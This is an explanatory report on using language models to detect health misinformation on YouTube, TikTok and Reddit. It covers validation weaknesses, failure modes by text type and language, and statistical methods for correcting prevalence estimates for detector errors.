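Labelling 164,085 videos for eight myths takes about 1.3 million labels. The pipeline used GPT-4o for 70,777 of them and the small models for the rest. Jung and colleagues compared the cost with that of two alternatives.

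| Method | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One expert labels every video | about 8,200 | $59,500 |
| GPT-4o labels every video | 1,240 | $21,800 |
| Full pipeline | 300 | $1,282 |

The estimated cost of using experts assumes the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which the team presents as a lower bound. At $50 an hour, experts would cost about $410,000. In practice, nobody would pay experts to review all 164,000 videos, because most were about something else and a keyword search could have removed many of them first. The realistic saving is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

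The pipeline's $1,282 cost also excludes GPT-4o's labels for the training videos, the tests of the other nine models and the team's time, and the six experts worked unpaid. The hours are not comparable either, because the pipeline's 300 hours are computing time. Training took 216 of them and would not need to be repeated for a second run with the same myths.

Cheaper models have since weakened the financial case for the small model. OpenAI lists *GPT-5.4 nano*, a 2026 model meant for tasks such as classification, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. At the opioid study's token counts, it could produce all 1.3 million labels for about $1,830, with no need to train a small model or write deferral rules. It would still need testing on the experts' videos.

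Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, used GPT-5.4 nano in this direct way to look for cancer misinformation in the results of TikTok searches about breast cancer. Precision and recall were both 0.84 on a test of only 50 items.

Anyone who wants to reuse the opioid pipeline may have to replace GPT-4o. According to an October 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company will shut off developers' access to the model on 14 January 2027. A new model would make different mistakes, so users would have to repeat the test against the expert labels.

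### What the team found on YouTube

About 20% of the search results supported at least one of the myths, 30% opposed them and the rest did neither. These figures come from labels by GPT-4o and the experts, not from the cheaper pipeline. The second myth, that addiction is a self-imposed condition, had the most support (9% of results) and the most opposition (23%).

Kratom was the worst topic, with 36% of search results supporting opioid myths and 22% opposing them. Methadone searches returned supporting videos just as often, but about 40% of their results opposed the myths. The choice of search terms may explain some of the difference, because the kratom list included "best kratom" and "kratom benefits", which are likely to bring up sellers and enthusiasts. But results for the single word "kratom" also leaned towards the myths.

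When YouTube's search results were sorted by relevance, the default, they leaned against every myth. Sorting by upload date, view count or rating shifted them towards the myths. Someone who sorted by upload date to find the latest news about a treatment would therefore tend to see worse information than someone who kept the default.

The pipeline labeled 4.9% of videos in the first round of recommendations as supporting a myth, but only 0.3% in the fifth, mainly because YouTube had drifted to unrelated subjects. Myth-supporting videos, however, led to another supporting video 12.7% of the time in the first round and 22.2% in the fifth, so viewers who stayed with them would have found more. The team collected the data without user accounts, so these results don't reflect how YouTube adapts to a person's history.

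The overall figures are probably less reliable than those for single myths because of how the team combined the eight labels. A video counted as supporting if it supported any myth and opposed none, so it had eight chances to be flagged wrongly. If each label had a 2% false-positive rate and the errors were independent, about 15% of harmless videos would get at least one false flag (1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.149). Real errors overlap, so the increase would be smaller.

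Two of the researchers labelled the 63 videos in the search results that supported some myths and opposed others, judging each by its main message. They agreed only modestly on the first 32 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.35), then discussed their differences and agreed better on the rest (0.69). Among the recommended videos, 193 were mixed in this way, and the researchers left 130 of them to another model, GPT-4.1.

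### How far the test scores can be trusted

The team first used GPT-4o to provisionally label each video from the searches as supporting myths, opposing them, neutral or irrelevant. They then drew the 310 test videos evenly from these groups. They had a good reason, since a random sample of 310 search results would have contained only about 25 videos supporting the first myth, rather than 70. But drawing evenly from groups labeled this way can make recall look too high.

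Suppose a detector scans 1,000 videos and flags 100, of which 80 really support a myth. Another 45 of the 900 unflagged videos also support it, so the detector has found 80 of 125, a true recall of 64%. If experts test it on all 100 flagged videos and a random 100 of the others, they will find the same 80 correct flags but only about five missed videos, so recall will appear to be 80 out of 85, or 94%. Counting each unflagged test video nine times would correct this, but Jung and colleagues do not mention any such adjustment. The distortion in their scores is probably smaller than in this example, because GPT-4o chose the videos with one set of instructions and was tested with another, but it could easily misclassify the same video both times.

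They also used the test videos to choose models, which can inflate the scores. They picked GPT-4o from the ten models by its score on the experts' labels, and chose the final version of each small model partly by its test score. The inflation is probably slight for GPT-4o, since it led on every myth. It may be larger for the small models, which had only 16 supporting videos for the fourth myth and 19 for the eighth.

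Any score for those two myths is very uncertain because it depends on a small number of videos. If a detector finds 15 of 19 supporting videos, its measured recall is 79%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 91%. For the kratom myth, the experts found only nine opposing videos, and that category accounts for a third of the macro F1 score.

The paper and its appendices report accuracy, macro F1 and weighted F1, which gives common categories more weight, but not precision or recall for each category. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the videos flagged as supporting a myth were flagged correctly, which a moderator would want to know first. For kratom, the F1 scores can be roughly estimated. Over 90% of the test videos were in the "neither" category, and the detector must have scored close to 1 on them. For the pipeline's average to be 0.81, the other two categories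 must average about 0.72. The score for supporting videos alone could be well above or below that.

The team ran a second check on 100 videos drawn at random from the recommendations. Two of the researchers labelled them, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.55), and settled their differences by discussion. Across the myths, the pipeline's accuracy ranged from 97% to 100% and its macro F1 from 0.77 to 1.00. This is good evidence that it usually does not flag irrelevant videos. But only one of the 100 videos supported the kratom myth, so the perfect score on that myth depends on a single video. The researchers warn that F1 scores are unstable here.

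All of these tests used only text, so the detector had no access to on-screen captions, product labels or a sarcastic speaker's expression. The experts could watch the video, although they often worked from the transcript. Jamie and colleagues gave their model one screenshot per video and no transcript, so it could miss anything the speaker said. Many current models accept both text and images, and using both would help with these problems but cost more per video.

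A bigger worry is that GPT-4o was involved in nearly every stage. It helped choose the test videos, produced the training labels, supplied the answers the team used to set the deferral rules, and decided the hard cases. If it regularly mistook patients' stories for support of a myth, the small model would learn the same mistake and be confident about it, because its confidence is an estimate of whether GPT-4o would agree. The expert labels are the only independent check. They can reveal such a mistake in testing, but nothing in the pipeline would catch it afterwards. No case goes to a person, however uncertain both models are, and the paper leaves deferral to experts for future work.

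The evidence is strong enough to support comparing topics on YouTube when the differences are large, and choosing videos for experts to review. Estimating exactly how common a myth is would require correcting for the detector's errors. The evidence does not justify removing individual videos automatically, especially for myths with few supporting examples.

### What the team says about oversight

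Jung and colleagues suggest that platforms could build the pipeline into their moderation to flag high-risk videos, and that health agencies could use it to track myths in real time. In their ethics statement, they add that the pipeline is "not intended to replace expert judgment" and that people should use it as a research tool "with appropriate expert oversight". Jamie and colleagues consider their own detector suitable for measuring misinformation across many videos and sorting cases for human review, but "not autonomous content moderation".

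Neither statement explains what the experts would do. The opioid paper does not specify who they should be, whether they should check every flagged video or a sample, or whether anyone should review the videos the detector did not flag. It also sets no error rate at which a platform or agency should stop using the detector, and does not specify who would add new myths to the list or handle complaints from people whose videos were wrongly flagged.

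## Where language models misread health claims

GPT-4o's macro F1 on the eight opioid myths stayed between 0.82 and 0.87. On other health texts, the same model has scored from 0.24 to 0.90, so a good result on one task doesn't predict results on another well. Errors are more common when the text is long, when the model has to apply a rule to choose a category, and when the meaning depends on the speaker's tone. The language of the text and references to very recent events also affect accuracy. Most published tests used models from 2023 to 2025, and a few 2026 results suggest that some errors have become rarer, so the scores below include the model's name.

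### Long texts

Checking one stated claim is easier than finding the false claims in a whole video. Balloli and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on both tasks, using transcripts from their dataset of TikTok pregnancy videos. The table shows how often each model matched the clinicians' majority label. The last row shows the score for a detector that never flags anything, calculated from the shares of inaccurate and harmful items in the dataset.

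| Model | Inaccuracy, single claim | Inaccuracy, whole video | Harm, single claim | Harm, whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 84% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 68% | 81% | 69% |
| MedGemma 27B | 80% | 68% | 85% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 67% | 82% | 74% |
| Never flags anything | 70% | 59% | 84% | 67% |

The paper's text describes a gap of about 15% between claims and videos, but its results show gaps of 3 to 12.5 percentage points. The length of the videos explains only part of these gaps. About 41% of the videos were inaccurate, compared with 30% of the claims, so a model that tends to answer "accurate" scores lower on videos even if it reads them just as well. The clinicians also agreed less often about whole videos, which makes those labels harder for any model to match.

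GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-14B did worse at judging harm in single claims than a detector that called every claim harmless (last row). MedGemma, which Google trained for medical use, did about one point better than that detector, and only Gemini was clearly ahead of it.

A possible remedy is to have a model split the transcript into separate claims and then check each one, but this worked poorly when Balloli and colleagues tried it while designing their labelling task. The extracted claims were inconsistently worded and sometimes wrong, and many had lost their context. For example, "It's safe after 12 weeks" can't be checked if only the previous sentence named the drug. Other models and worked examples didn't solve the problem, so the clinicians marked the passages by hand.

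Language models also struggled with long documents in a study by UKHSA staff. The February 2025 revision of *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks* (Harris, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven openly downloadable models on listing the drugs involved in reports of side effects, using passages of up to 6,000 characters from medical articles. None scored above 0.36. The models often listed too much or copied a phrase of the wrong length. The scores were low partly because an answer had to match the label exactly.

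### False claims in clinical wording

A false claim is harder to catch in a document that looks professional. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested 20 models on this for a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, which *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarises. Doctors took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. They also picked 140 health myths from public forums and checked a set of short invented cases. The models had to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information.

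Overall, the models accepted the false claim nearly a third of the time. They accepted it nearly half the time when it was in a discharge note, and far less often when it was a forum myth. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted a note advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that the wording of a claim affects the models' answers more than its accuracy does.

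Length and context may explain much of the difference between the models' results on discharge notes and forum posts, so the comparison doesn't quite establish the cause. The false advice in a discharge note was surrounded by correct advice, while many of the forum myths were well known and rebuttals of them were probably in the models' training data. The models also did well on the short invented cases, even though doctors had written those too.

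Another part of the study gives better evidence for the effect of wording. The researchers presented the same cases with ten kinds of bad argument. The models accepted false claims more often when the argument appealed to authority, and less often, about one time in eight, when it appealed to popularity. Since the underlying claims were the same, the framing must have caused the change.

*Large language models and misinformation*, the University of Nebraska Medical Center's repost of a comment from the journal, reports that medically trained models did consistently worse than general ones and that GPT-4o accepted the fewest false claims. MedGemma fit this pattern on the pregnancy videos, where it was no better than GPT-4o mini at spotting inaccuracy.

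Supplement advertisements and text written by language models may read like discharge notes, though few other social media posts do. *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models* (Malek, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) explains that detectors trained only on people's informal posts do worse on falsehoods written by AI, because these have the formal style of a health agency. The team trained BERT, a small 2018 model, on both informal and formal texts about COVID-19 and reported that one of its error rates on AI-written misinformation fell by 44%. They did not test it on live social media.

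### Categories that depend on a rule

Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, December 2024) performed best overall in UKHSA's tests, which covered 16 tasks. It scored 0.94 (micro F1) at deciding whether a restaurant review reported a stomach illness, and 0.53 at classifying how a person had been in contact with someone infected.

The second task used invented answers modelled on questionnaires from the mpox outbreak. The instructions contained an epidemiological protocol, and the model had to identify which of the protocol's rules applied to each answer. Everyday knowledge is enough to recognise food poisoning, but it doesn't help in choosing between "Rule 2" and "Rule 3". Many answers also discussed sex, which developers often filter out of training data.

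Worked examples help a lot with this kind of task. When Harris and colleagues added ten borderline cases to the instructions, nearly all the models' scores rose by more than ten percentage points. They found similar gains on a task closer to health claims, classifying sentences from medical papers as stating a correlation, a possible cause or a definite cause. The best score on that task without examples was 0.64, from GPT-4 Turbo. A detector that confuses "is linked to" with "causes" will misjudge a lot of health news, so its instructions are worth supplementing with examples of that distinction.

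Average scores can hide failures on single categories. In *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PH-LLM, a family of models based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to read social-media posts about health. They tested the models on 39 tasks without worked examples. The largest model averaged 57.9% on the 19 English tasks and 61.4% on the 20 in other languages, compared with 50.7% and 59.1% for GPT-4o.

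One of the English tasks was to find COVID-19 posts in the category "false fact or prevention", which is close to what a health agency would want from a detector. PH-LLM had an F1 score of 24.2% and GPT-4o had 24.1%. A detector that flagged every post would score about the same if 14% of the posts belonged to the category. On conspiracy theories in the same dataset, the two models scored 78% and 82%.

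The four other large models in that comparison scored between 23.5% and 25.1% on false facts. Since six models of very different sizes scored within two points of each other, the problem is more likely to be the category than the models. "False fact or prevention" joins two ideas, and a person given only that phrase would also struggle to guess what the original labellers meant. The labellers may also have applied it inconsistently. In either case, a better model would not help much, but a list of specific claims might.

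Misunderstood instructions probably explain some of the strangest scores in the study. Qwen 2.5 72B reached an F1 of 82% at recognising which Chinese posts about vaccines came from personal accounts, so it could evidently read Chinese, but it scored only 8% at recognising which posts accepted vaccination. PH-LLM, with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 83% on the second task.

Safety filters, which are models that screen what users write and what chatbots answer, have the opposite problem because their developers have already fixed the categories. Balloli and colleagues ran three of them on the pregnancy material. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged two of the 56 questions (3.6%), including "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?", which it classified as violence. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged no questions but flagged 4.2% of the answers, mostly as "specialized advice". Nearly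 all the answers contained medical advice, so it's unclear why the filter flagged only those. These filters can't replace a detector of false health claims, and a platform that runs one first could block the questions that most need a good answer.

### Tone, sarcasm and intent

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 with human annotators on posts from X. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, identified misinformation with 67.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the annotators. The researchers take this as evidence that people are still better at the task.

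The comparison between the human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo is weak evidence. The annotators were University of Bristol students, and the researchers chose the final 18 from a group of 25 partly because they had matched the correct labels, which raises the human score. The paper reports that 88% of the posts were misinformation, but the models' precision and recall fit a test of 61 posts, 44 of which (72%) contained misinformation. With either percentage, flagging every post would have scored higher than both the students and GPT-4 Turbo. If there were 61 posts, the students and GPT-4 Turbo differed by fewer than two posts, and GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 12 of the 17 posts without misinformation. One of the paper's tables also lists a score of 72.1% for the model when it reasoned step by step, which would put it ahead of the students.

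The gap was larger on questions about what a writer meant. GPT-4 Turbo matched the annotators' panel on perception and intent, which includes sarcasm, only 23.8% of the time, compared with about 60% for individual annotators. This comparison also favours the annotators, because each of them belonged to the panel, but that can't fully explain a 36-point gap.

GPT-4 Turbo mistook a satire of health misinformation for actual misinformation. When a post promoted raw vegetable juice as a cure for serious illness, the models treated it as a personal story and did not flag it. They also interpreted a doubtful claim about pregnancy as an expression of surprise or curiosity. In the last two cases, the models judged the post by what the writer appeared to be doing and overlooked the claim.

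A language model can misjudge a video's tone when it works from a transcript, which leaves out how the words were spoken. *Leveraging AI for Analysis of Digital Health Information on Cancer Prevention* (Komsany, 2026) compared GPT-4 with human coders on 30 popular Arabic TikTok videos. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was perfect (1.0) on which cancer a video discussed and very high (0.94) on a five-point quality score. On tone it was 0.15, barely better than chance. The coders had counted a raised voice or a dramatic pause as emotional, but GPT-4 had only the transcribed words. A person with the same transcripts might have done little better, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 reads Arabic badly.

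A model's confidence is least useful for these cases. In Wojtczak and colleagues' study, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.72 on questions about a post's content but only 0.33 on questions about intent, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Balloli and colleagues asked their models to rate their confidence in each answer about a pregnancy claim, and the ratings matched the models' accuracy fairly well. The match was closest for MedGemma and Gemini, although MedGemma's answers were often wrong. A system that passes uncertain cases to a person, as the opioid team proposed for future work, should therefore work reasonably well for plain factual claims. It could miss sarcastic posts, because the model misreads them without giving a low confidence rating.

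### Language and dialect

Language models learn from far more English than Bangla, and Farid and colleagues measured how much this matters for small models that can run offline. They used software to translate the transcripts of 286 videos, mainly about mental health, into Bangla and had two native speakers correct the translations. The models had to extract the health claims and identify the false ones. The team published the results in July 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025.

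| Model | F1, English | F1, Bangla | Precision, Bangla | Recall, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42% | 64% | 81% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 56% | 86% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 23% | 50% | 15% |
| Ministral 8B | 20% | 17% | 36% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19% | 15% | 41% | 9% |

Three of the five models did worse in Bangla. Qwen3-8B did equally well in both languages, and Phi-4 did 21 points better in Bangla, which is hard to explain because the Bangla texts were translations of the English ones. Phi-4's gain may have more to do with how the team matched extracted claims to the expert's list than with skill in Bangla. Low recall is the more reliable finding. Even Phi-4 missed nearly half of the claims the expert had marked, and Gemma missed over 90%. An agency using one of these models would greatly underestimate how common false claims are among Bangla speakers.

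Real posts would probably be even harder. A corrected translation of an English video is in standard Bangla, without the slang, mixed languages and improvised spelling of a family WhatsApp group. It also contains only myths that circulate in English.

Arabic dialects add a further difficulty because they vary widely from Morocco to Iraq. According to Komsany, TikTok lacks moderation tools for North African dialects, and some of the people labelling its training data are not native speakers. Users who expect the platform to censor them also use "algospeak", coded words or spellings that software won't recognise. Large models can often tell the dialects apart but may still misjudge what people say in them. GPT-4o scored 80% on identifying dialects in the PH-LLM benchmark, but only 52% on a separate task of classifying misinformation in Arabic.

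### Claims newer than the model or its labels

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. If regulators withdraw a drug a month later, the model may classify a correct warning about it as false. A small model trained on expert labels will likewise keep applying the experts' old judgement until someone labels new texts. People also reword false claims and make small edits to them, and Malek and colleagues point out that a system built to answer specific claims can fail when this happens.

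The usual remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the claim. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*, built such a system from GPT-4 and the abstracts of about 127,000 papers on COVID-19. It converts each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the claim, and retrieves the abstracts whose numbers are most similar. GPT-4 then judges the claim and names the paper it relied on. In the best version, GPT-4 also checks whether the retrieved abstracts are relevant and, if they aren't, rewrites the search and tries again.

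GPT-4's accuracy on 500 claims from social media and news was 85.6% without retrieval, 94.6% with the basic system and 97.3% with the best one. The best system made about four-fifths fewer errors than GPT-4 without retrieval. The gain was smaller on 500 claims that GPT-4 had written from the same papers, where accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.8%.

The test conditions were easy. Half of the claims were true and half false, and many were as simple as "Avocado and mint tea cure coronavirus". The abstracts ran to January 2024, so researchers had had up to four years to study the pandemic's early rumours. In the first weeks of a new outbreak, there would be almost no papers to retrieve, and nobody would yet know whether many claims were true. Li and colleagues instructed the model to indicate when it couldn't determine an answer, but every test claim was labelled true or false, so the test didn't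 measure how well the model identifies questions that are still open.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. In one published answer, a system accepted the false claim that scientists had confirmed pangolins gave people COVID-19. It then discussed papers about a second wave of infections, which it had apparently retrieved by mistake. The system named its sources, so a reviewer could spot the problem quickly.

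A search of the open web may be less useful than a library of research papers. When Balloli and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash use Google Search, its accuracy didn't change on pregnancy claims and fell by 3.7 points on whole videos. They suggest that searches for unusual statements may lead to untrustworthy pages. The test had only about 30 items, so a drop of 3.7 points is a single item and doesn't show that search does harm. Still, the lack of improvement suggests that the large gain in the COVID-19 study won't necessarily carry over to other subjects.

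### What newer models and richer input change

Models that accept sound and video can address the problem in the Arabic study directly, because the recording captures a raised voice. They may help less with judging whether a claim is true. Balloli and colleagues' transcripts already included on-screen text and a description of the pictures, and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed about as well when given the video itself. These models should help most with videos in which the delivery or an image changes the meaning of the words, such as a sarcastic imitation of a wellness influencer.

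Larger models tend to accept fewer false claims. In the Lancet Digital Health study, models with under 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while most with over 30 billion accepted fewer than 25%. There were exceptions, and in the pregnancy study, four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters got similar scores.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It tested 21 models, several of them from 2026, on Reddit posts about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. Two specialists in cancer care labelled 400 posts, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. The models the team selected had a recall of 0.98 and a weighted F1 of about 0.89. For the 390 posts in the final test, those scores imply roughly three missed posts and 40 wrongly flagged ones.

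GPT-4 Turbo and other models of its time treated the vegetable-juice cure as a personal story and did not flag it. Reddit's cancer forums are full of such stories, yet the 2026 models missed almost nothing that the specialists considered misinformation, and most of their errors were false positives. Missed claims in short English posts have probably become much rarer.

The way the team chose posts made the test easier. Misinformation is rare in these forums, so the team used four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to find 200 posts that the models agreed were misinformation and 200 that they agreed were not. The specialists never saw the posts on which the models disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest. Misinformation that all four models missed could only have appeared among the 200 posts they agreed were not misinformation, a tiny sample of the forums.

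The specialists found misinformation in 161 of the 400 posts, so at least 39 of the models' 200 unanimous flags were wrong or unclear. The team later relied on agreement between models again to pick out 1,730 posts from the remaining 133,813. Models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake, which a unanimous vote won't reveal.

Newer models still struggle to judge how dangerous a claim is. Pessianzadeh and colleagues asked the specialists and the models to rate the risk of each piece of misinformation as low, moderate or high, and both found it difficult. The two specialists agreed closely on whether a post contained misinformation (kappa 0.85) but much less on its risk (kappa 0.30). Because the risk labels are so uncertain, a model could get much better at judging risk without scoring higher.

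## Why errors matter differently for counts and for single posts

A detector with the same recall and specificity on two collections of posts can have far lower precision on one of them, because precision also depends on how common the claim is. A platform that removes posts needs high precision, since every wrong flag affects somebody. An agency that only wants to know how common a claim is can accept much lower precision, because it can estimate the detector's errors and correct the total.

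### Why most flags for a rare claim are wrong

Suppose a detector finds 85% of the videos that support a myth (a recall of 0.85) and wrongly flags 1% of the videos that don't (a specificity of 0.99). The table shows its results for 100,000 videos in which the myth is fairly common and another 100,000 in which it is rare.

| | 4.9% support the myth | 0.3% support the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that support it | 4,900 | 300 |
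| Flagged correctly | 4,165 | 255 |
| Flagged wrongly | 951 | 997 |
| Precision | 81% | 20% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. It makes about 1,000 wrong flags each time, because nearly all the videos are harmless either way, but in the second column it has far fewer supporting videos to find. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

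The two percentages are the shares of videos that Jung and colleagues' pipeline labelled as myth-supporting in the first and fifth rounds of YouTube recommendations. These shares may differ from the true prevalence. The error rates are assumed because the opioid paper doesn't report recall or specificity. The example therefore shows how far precision can fall, but doesn't estimate the opioid pipeline's precision.

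This detector is 85 times as likely to flag a supporting video as any other video (0.85 / 0.01). Most of its flags are wrong when other videos outnumber supporting ones by more than 85 to 1, which means a prevalence below about 1.2%.

The best model in the UKHSA test had a precision of 88.5% on restaurant reviews, 37% of which reported a stomach illness. If only 1% of reviews reported illness and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 11%. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the test left out the reviews that were easiest to classify.

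*HALLMARK* (2026) examines this problem in tools that detect made-up citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are made up, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are real. By the formula, it must be only about twice as likely to flag a made-up citation as a real one. When 1–2% of citations are made up, even the best tool raises four or five false alarms for each correct flag. But the tools rank the same at any prevalence. A test set full of myths can therefore help an agency choose between detectors, but the precision measured on it won't apply to a normal feed.

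### Correcting a count for known error rates

The share of posts that a detector flags is a mixture of correct and wrong flags:

observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

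The numerator subtracts the flags the detector would produce even if nobody made the claim. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the posts it missed. In the rare-myth example, the detector flagged 1,252 of 100,000 videos, or 1.252%. The correction gives (0.01252 − 0.01) / 0.84 = 0.003, which is exactly the true share of 0.3%, even though four out of five flags were wrong. Researchers who classify text call this formula the adjusted count method. *AuAu* (2026), for example, uses it in an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models.

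The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The next table applies it to the shares reported in the opioid study, keeping recall at 0.85 and varying specificity.

| Assumed specificity | True share if the detector flags 4.9% | True share if the detector flags 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6% | −0.83% |
| 0.997 | 5.4% | 0% |
| 0.998 | 5.5% | 0.12% |
| 0.999 | 5.7% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.35% |

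A negative share is impossible. A detector with a specificity of 0.99 would flag about 1% of a collection that contained no myths, so it could not have flagged only 0.3%. The real specificity on those videos must have been at least 0.997. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. This hides a useful warning, because an impossible result may mean that the validation data don't fit the population under study, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

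The choice of specificity hardly matters for the more common claim, whose estimated share stays between 4.6% and 5.8%, but it matters a lot for the rare one. The rare claim's true share could be zero or slightly higher than reported, depending on the third decimal place of the specificity, which few studies measure well. Jung and colleagues checked 100 random recommended videos, and the pipeline made no mistakes on two of the myths. But a detector with a 3% false-positive rate would still make no mistakes on 100 harmless videos about one time in twenty. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%, experts would have to label about 3,000 harmless videos and find no wrong flags.

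A reported share of 0.3% is therefore good evidence that a claim is rare, but poor evidence of how rare. The opioid study found that support for the myths declined from the first round of recommendations to the fifth, and that finding is still credible. If the error rates were the same in both rounds, the true share in the first round must have been at least 4.6%. But support could have fallen sixteenfold or a hundredfold.

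Uncertainty about a test's specificity can make the estimate from a medical survey very imprecise too. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, and correcting for these error rates lowered the prevalence estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the specificity, which the validation study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

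Asking a model the same question many times, or asking several models, doesn't provide the missing error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that a model's answers alone can't determine the true share, however many there are, and that errors are probably related across prompts and models. A researcher who assumes limits on the error rates can still calculate a range for the true share. For example, if a detector flags 0.3% of posts, its recall is at least 0.7, and its specificity is unknown, the true share is between zero and 0.43%.

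*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses three or more imperfect labels for each text and no expert labels. Any such method depends on an assumption about how the labellers' errors are related, which is risky when the labellers are models that may make the same mistakes.

### Correcting a count with a random expert sample

An agency can also measure the error in its count directly, without working out recall and specificity. Experts label a random sample of the posts that the detector scanned, and the agency compares the two sets of labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method. For a simple share, the formula is:

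corrected share = detector's share in the whole collection − (detector's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

Suppose a detector flags 3.0% of 100,000 posts as supporting a myth. Experts label 1,000 of the posts, drawn at random, and find that 25 support it. The detector flagged 34 of the same 1,000, of which 20 were correct and 14 wrong, and it missed 5. The share it flagged in the sample was 0.9 percentage points too high (3.4 − 2.5), so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1%.

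The experts' 2.5% is also a valid estimate, but the corrected one is a little more precise. The detector flagged a slightly higher share of posts in the sample than in the whole collection, so the sample probably contained a higher share of myths too. The corrected estimate accounts for this difference.

| Method | Estimated share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 3.0% | none that allows for its errors |
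| Expert sample alone | 2.5% | 1.5% to 3.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.3% | 1.6% to 3.0% |

The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which adjusts how much weight the detector's labels get. A weight of 0 ignores the detector, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight in this example is about 0.58. With a suitable weight, the method is essentially never worse than using the expert labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the detector is biased.

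How much expert time this saves depends on the detector. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) found in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the proportional reduction in expert labels is roughly equal to R², the share of the variation in the expert labels that the detector's labels explain. In the example R² is 0.46, so the tuned method needs a little over half as many expert labels as experts working alone. This saving is useful, but much smaller than people might expect from the cost of running a model. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities for each category, instead of only its top choice, can affect the efficiency of such corrections.

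A very small expert sample can give valid uncertainty ranges, but they are likely to be too wide to be of much use. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated collections of 500 items with labels for only 50. The method's 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, as they should, but averaged 19 to 43 percentage points wide. When the simulated model could barely tell the categories apart, its ratings added almost no information to the 50 labels.

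Experts can label some kinds of posts at a higher rate than others. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) describes design-based supervised learning, which works as long as every post has a known chance of selection above zero. An agency could send experts half of the flagged posts and 1% of the others. Each flagged post in the sample would then count twice, because it stands for two posts, and each unflagged one would count 100 times.

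Egami and colleagues tried the method on 500 texts from a misinformation dataset, using labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model that was right 78% of the time. Without correction, the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels per trial, the bias disappeared and the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 when using the expert labels alone.

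These corrections fail if the experts' sample doesn't come from the posts being counted. Labels for last year's posts, or for posts from another platform, measure the detector's errors on those posts. The corrections also fail if the agency used the same sample to improve the detector's instructions. And they can only move the count towards what the experts would have found. If the experts label every parent's story about a vaccine as a false claim, the corrected count will include those stories.

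The prevalence of very rare claims remains difficult to estimate. If 0.3% of posts support a claim, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains only about three of them, and finding three is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.06% to 0.87%. The calculations are easy by comparison, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages that do them.

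### Checking the posts that the detector left alone

To fill the gap that New York's restaurant pilot left, experts also have to read a sample of the unflagged posts.

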